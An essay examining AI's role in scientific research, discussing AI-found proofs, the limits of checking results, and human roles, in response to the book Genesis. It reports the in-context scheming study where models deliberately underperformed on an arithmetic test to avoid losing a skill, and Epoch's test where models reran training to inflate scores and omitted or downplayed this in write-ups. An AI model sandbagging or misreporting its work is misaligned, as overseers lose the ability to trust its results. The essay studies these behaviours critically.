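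In October 2026 Alman and Vassilevska Williams improved on a proof that an AI had found. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Simple methods take about n² steps for a list of n numbers, and the 3SUM hypothesis was that no method could lower the exponent below 2. Their paper, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (2026), refuted the hypothesis by lowering the exponent to 1.9992. For a million numbers that saves about 1 percent of the steps, before any overheads, which is too little to matter in practice. The result matters in theory because computer scientists had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems were hard.

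Vassilevska Williams wrote in a note on the work that an internal Anthropic model had produced the proof and that the two researchers then simplified and strengthened it, which would have been hard to do without understanding it. The 2023 essay predicts that machine knowledge will outpace human understanding, but in this case people understood the proof by the time the paper appeared.

Experts were eager to study these answers because the problems were famous, but they may never bother with the ten-thousandth machine-written theorem. Some proofs also remain difficult to understand however much people study them. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, using a computer to work through nearly 2,000 cases. In 2005 Georges Gonthier announced a version of the proof that proof-checking software had verified in full. Nobody seriously doubts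 the theorem, but many mathematicians still feel they don't know why it's true.

### Laboratories have no proof checker

Mathematics is a misleading example because its results are easier to check than those in the rest of science. A theorem follows from its assumptions, so no observation can refute it. A claim about a drug depends on what happens in the body, so researchers have to test it. Even the large rentosertib trial will test only one claim about one drug, and its result will have a margin of error. An experiment also covers only the conditions that the researchers tried, whereas a proof covers every case in the theorem. Lean could verify a proof about a mathematical model of a cell, but the model's prediction would still be wrong if the model left out something important.

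In laboratory science, repeated testing can substitute for an explanation. Biologists use AlphaFold's predictions without a theory of folding because experimenters have compared many of them with measured protein shapes. This method works well when tests are cheap and numerous. It works badly for health advice whose effects take forty years to appear, and it hardly works at all for solar geoengineering, because a full test of a model's recommendation would have to be run on the Earth itself.

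So people should be most reluctant to accept a machine's unexplained answer where they can't test it well. *Genesis* comes close to the opposite view. In a passage on security that Losey quotes, it expresses the hope that people will "accept the impartiality of a mechanical third party as necessarily superior" to human self-interest, much as a divorcing couple accepts a mediator. But nobody can rerun an international crisis to find out whether the machine's advice prevented a war. Since advice in diplomacy usually can't be tested, it's strange to welcome unexplained authority there while fearing it in science, where results can often be checked.

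### Research that is quietly worse

The hope also assumes that the machine is impartial. The 2023 essay expressed less confidence in this and raised the possibility that an AI's apparent mistakes are deliberate.

Meinke, Schoen and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, found something similar. They gave AI models documents to read before an arithmetic test. In one version, the documents said that the developers would remove the model's arithmetic skill if it scored above 50 percent. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99 percent right when the documents gave it a reason to do well, and 34 percent when they gave it a reason to do badly.

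Only three of the six models did this. The researchers had also planted the documents, and developers have long since replaced all six models, so the experiment is a poor guide to how often AI underperforms on purpose in ordinary work.

An arithmetic test shows a gap in the protection that checking provides, though it doesn't show that AI is making unnoticed mistakes in biology. A proof checker catches a false proof, and an experiment can expose a drug that doesn't work, but neither will catch a model that gives up on a good idea and reports that it led nowhere. Scientists abandon most of their ideas, and a laboratory that relies on AI to decide which ones to drop will rarely repeat the work, so it has only the model's report to go on. In these cases, how the model reached its conclusion matters a great deal, though it matters little for a proof that a computer has checked.

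### Knowledge that its owners keep secret

*Genesis* also predicts that some discoveries will be dangerous because they are correct. Ferguson highlights its warning that an AI without proper controls could amass knowledge for destructive purposes.

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes an experiment in which researchers changed their company's drug-design software to favour toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours, the software generated 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX and new molecules that it predicted would be even more poisonous. The researchers made none of them and left the new designs out of the paper.

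Readers therefore can't examine the evidence about the new molecules for themselves and have to trust the researchers. This is a little like what *Genesis* warned of, but the cause is different. The researchers withheld the designs because they decided, sensibly, that publishing them would help poisoners. Nothing suggests that the chemistry is beyond human understanding.

Secrecy of this kind has a long history in cryptography. In the 1970s the US National Security Agency helped shape the internal tables of DES, a new encryption standard, and wouldn't explain the choices behind them. Outsiders suspected a hidden weakness. Around 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a powerful method of attack, and DES turned out to resist it unusually well. The designers of DES had known about the method and kept it secret. The suspicion about the tables was mistaken, but outsiders had no good evidence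 of that for some fifteen years.

If an AI found a way to break a widely used code, its owners could often prove it before revealing the method, by solving a public challenge such as forging a digital signature. But the proof would tell attackers which algorithm to study. Once everyone had moved to a safer code, the owners would have less reason to keep the method secret, though publishing it would still let anyone who had stored old encrypted messages read them.

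## What human scientists would still do

Checking an AI's discoveries is one job that people could keep. *Genesis* also leaves room for scientists to:

- choose which questions to study;
- judge whether the answers are any good, and work out what they mean;
- decide what research is for and what it must not do;
- do research because they enjoy it, whether or not anyone needs them to.

Some of these jobs are much safer than others. People will keep choosing questions and judging answers only as long as they can add something to what AI does. Deciding what research is for depends more on authority than skill, just as patients keep their say over their treatment even though their doctors know more. Losey quotes the book's conclusion that humans should "retain and exercise the power of conscious choice" (p. 207). People could also do research for fun even if they add nothing to what AI does,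 though someone would have to pay for equipment such as telescopes.

For now, people mostly still choose the questions and judge the answers, even in mathematics, where AI is strongest. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) notes that human researchers set the agenda, supply the first strategies and have to make sense of the results. That last step can take a lot of work. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that came out in November runs to about 17 million lines of code, and a proof checker accepted it before people had time to understand it.

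### Passivity and displacement

Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt worry that many people could become "primarily passive consumers of AI-generated content" (p. 148). They aren't much worried about the loss of paid work. They point out that "the rich and the retired" already live well without working, and predict that after a hard transition people will go on working "for pleasure and pride" (pp. 158–159).

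Both passages are about work in general. The book's remark about "displacement in scientific or other academic endeavors" is an aside in the chapter on security. Losey quotes it in a group of extracts cited to pages 120, 124 and 135–136. Its point is that people may accept a machine's superiority more readily in security than in scholarship, so the authors seem to expect scientists to mind being displaced.

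In his review of *Genesis* for The Times of Israel, Daniel S. Smith quotes a warning about "diminished inquisitiveness" as people entrust more of the quest for knowledge to AI, but he gives no source. The quote probably comes from the 2023 Wall Street Journal essay, which Mundie didn't co-write, rather than from the book.

Chess partly supports the prediction about pleasure and pride. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and huge numbers of people still play. But chess players compete against each other, and their tournaments ban computers. Much of the pride in research comes from being the first to discover something, and a ban on computers can't restore that once a machine has made the discovery.

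### Mundie's new species

Mundie thinks AI will do more than take over some of the work. He told Thoman that AI is the first invention that "doesn't stop at being a tool", and that as it gains agency and becomes superintelligent, people will discover they have "birthed a new species". By agency he means the ability to make decisions and act on them.

His reasons are that AI will be more intelligent than people, will have polymathic abilities they lack, and will do valuable things on its own. Even if all of this is true, it doesn't make AI a species. Living species reproduce and evolve, whereas an AI model exists because a company trained it. AI can also act alone without having its own aims, just as an autopilot can fly a plane for hours without help to a destination the airline chose.

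The word "species" adds a claim about AI's standing. Mundie compares rules for AI to the rules societies make for animals and other humans, and he expects a long period of "co-evolution". *Genesis* is more careful. On page 205 it encourages coexistence but warns against premature coevolution, and it leaves open whether an AI could ever have dignity.

Whether AI is called a tool or a species affects who is responsible for its research. If AI is a tool that can act by itself, whoever set it to work must answer for what it investigates. Calling it a species makes it easier for that person to say the AI decided what to investigate.

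AI's closest equivalent to reproduction is its growing role in building the next generation of AI. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* describes agents that write code, run experiments and sometimes test their own ideas, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. If AI could do all of this without people, Mundie's comparison would be much stronger. Two studies from 2026 tested how close AI is to doing so.

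### Two tests of AI working alone

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a way of training AI. Each model got 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips, no internet access, and the task of beating a strong existing method. Epoch then compared the improvement with that of SDPO, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

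OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. Epoch put the figure at 15 percent after adjusting for how much the method slowed training, and even that smaller gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 2 percent, effectively zero, in Epoch's full report.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. When they got stuck, they repeated almost the same training run and kept the best scores. If luck typically moves a score up or down by one point, the best of ten identical runs will be about a point and a half too high on average, even if the method is useless. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

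Newer models did better, probably because their training data included the SDPO paper, but they still fell short of SDPO. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning it. So having good ideas is only part of the difficulty, because the models also struggled to carry out an idea already shown to work.

Epoch tested only one task, and it picked SDPO because the method had succeeded. Most people who try to invent a better training method fail too. The result therefore doesn't show that AI is 15 percent as good as a human researcher.

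In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to ordinary science. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 to spend on the model, plus computing time for experiments. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data no longer resemble the data a model learned from. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

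The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who had made predictions on this point had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The research was still bad. On a scale from 1 to 6, one paper got a 2 and the other a 1. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments and then presented the failures as findings. Their AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents needed to start again, but they mostly responded by adding caveats.

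These agents were more honest than Epoch's models. The researchers found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data, and the agents gave up impressive claims when the evidence went against them. But they lacked a sense of when an answer was good enough.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. They had also spent months answering the same questions their own way, which may have made them harsher. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways in a repeat of one experiment. Better models have come out since, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that those two and four others all fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee on Epoch's own work tasks.

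### The Cohen–Lenstra proof

In December 2026, Google DeepMind announced a result that makes AI look far more capable. It concerns the familiar rule that each whole number breaks into primes in only one way, as 6 breaks into 2 × 3. The rule can fail in larger number systems. If √−5 counts as a number, 6 is also (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5), and none of these four factors breaks down any further.

Mathematicians use an object called the class group to measure how badly the rule fails. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra made predictions about class groups in number systems like this one, which contain the square root of a negative number. Each class group has at least one element x for which x⁵ = 1, and they predicted that the average number of such elements would be exactly 2. Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn had proved the matching statement for x³ = 1 in 1971, but nobody had proved the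 one for x⁵ = 1.

Cogentic, a team of AI agents running on an internal version of Google's Gemini 4, proved it. Some agents try different approaches, and others review the drafts on the assumption that every step is wrong. A shared record keeps the dead ends and the intermediate results that survive review. 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026) explains the main trick. The agents replaced x⁵ = 1 with two simpler conditions, y = x² and y² = 1/x, which together are equivalent to it. They then used ergodic theory, which studies the long-run behaviour of moving systems, to show that the remaining errors cancel out.

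*Genesis* hopes for this sort of link between fields, though this one is fairly modest because number theorists had used ergodic theory before.

Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) relays DeepMind's statement that the system made the discovery under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano. 新智元 describes more fully what people contributed. Cogentic first proved that the average stays below some fixed limit, which was already a major result, and the team pushed it to find the exact value. Pagano did not understand the proof well enough to extract its central idea until Cogentic had found that value. He then turned the idea into a general method and gave it back to the agents, which used it to find a new proof of the 1971 theorem and further results.

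People decided that a good answer wasn't enough, the judgement that the agents in the Kirgis study lacked. Pagano also saw that a trick for one problem could work on many others, and the agents did nearly all the work between those two steps.

AI systems may not always need even that much help. Faisal (2026), in *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day*, reports that a week earlier Cogentic had produced six papers with no human involvement after the initial prompt. Somebody still chose the problems, but that is a smaller role than mathematicians are used to. "Guided by a mathematician" could mean almost anything, so Feng, Luong and colleagues (2026) make a good proposal in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*. They want mathematicians to grade results by how independently the AI worked, and to publish "human-AI interaction cards" that record who did what.

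### Questions with and without a clear verdict

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where a machine can verify the answer and its performance on open-ended ones. The proof and the two rejected papers fit this description well. But Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also worked on the Kirgis study, so their essay isn't independent support for that study.

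Epoch's test fits less well, because the models failed even though it had a clear score. They probably failed because the score was slow to obtain and noisy. A proof checker gives the same result every time, while a training run takes hours and its result depends partly on luck. Laboratory experiments are also slow and noisy, so human judgement is likely to matter for longer in biology than in pure mathematics.

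Letting AI choose the questions also carries a risk. An AI that developers have rewarded for verifiable answers may tend to choose problems that have them, which would add to the narrowing of research topics already under way.

### How mathematicians are reacting

Many young mathematicians are not looking forward to working for pleasure and pride. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) collected anonymous answers from graduate students and postdocs at almost 60 institutions. According to DeepTech, nearly 70 percent of the 268 respondents said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics, and more than three quarters said the speed of AI was reducing their motivation. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) adds that 76.3 percent expected more difficulty getting an academic post.

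Over half of the respondents who used AI in their research disliked using it. Many paid for it anyway, and about 17 percent of all respondents spent $200 a month on the most expensive ChatGPT subscription. DeepTech attributes this mainly to fear of falling behind.

The survey started as a questionnaire within one department and spread from there, so people who were upset about AI were probably more likely to answer. It also doesn't distinguish lost enjoyment from worry about jobs, and a student with a secure income might enjoy mathematics as much as ever. Still, these people chose a hard subject largely because they love it, and if they are losing heart, the book's confident claim that people will adjust looks premature. The answers also came in before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

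Computer scientists have tried to keep people responsible for understanding results. The committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, said in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Under its experimental rules for 2027, authors may use AI, but an author must explain each paper in a video, and nobody may submit more than five papers. In November the public list showed 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years.

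An author could memorise an explanation that an AI wrote, so the video is a weak test. But it's a sensible one, because learning to explain a proof is a good part of understanding it. The rule doesn't require the author to have thought of the question or found the answer.

### Doxa and a trust architecture

*Genesis* suggests, as one remedy, that AI learn "doxa", the unwritten norms of a society. Programmers can't enter these as rules, because nobody has a complete list. An AI would have to pick them up from examples of how people behave, much as children do.

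Science has norms of this kind too. Researchers know not to repeat an experiment until it gives a nice result and then report only that result. But Epoch's transcripts show that knowing a norm is not enough to make an AI follow it, since both models recognised that their reruns would inflate their scores and went ahead anyway.

A field's norms can also be wrong. Most geologists in the 1920s thought continental drift was absurd, and an AI that had absorbed their attitudes might have advised against studying it. Societies disagree about issues like editing embryos, so somebody would have to decide whose norms the AI should learn.

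Mundie proposes a "trust architecture". He told Thoman that the debates about AI safety and alignment are fundamentally about trust, and that solving them one at a time won't work. Each developer now makes its best effort, but he wants society to impose requirements on how AI systems behave, and a coalition of countries to agree on how to trust AIs and each other's use of them. He also thinks AI is better suited than people to working out such complicated rules.

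Common requirements would improve on best efforts. But if an AI helps write them, people first need a reason to trust that AI, and Mundie doesn't give one. He also doesn't say who would enforce the requirements.

Even a perfect trust architecture would mostly settle what AI must not do. It could forbid research on nerve agents and still leave millions of permitted questions, without settling who chooses among them. Who chooses currently depends heavily on who has access to the best models. Pagano could hand his idea back to Cogentic because he is a visiting researcher at DeepMind, while a number theorist with an equally good idea and no connection to Google would have had to ask for access.
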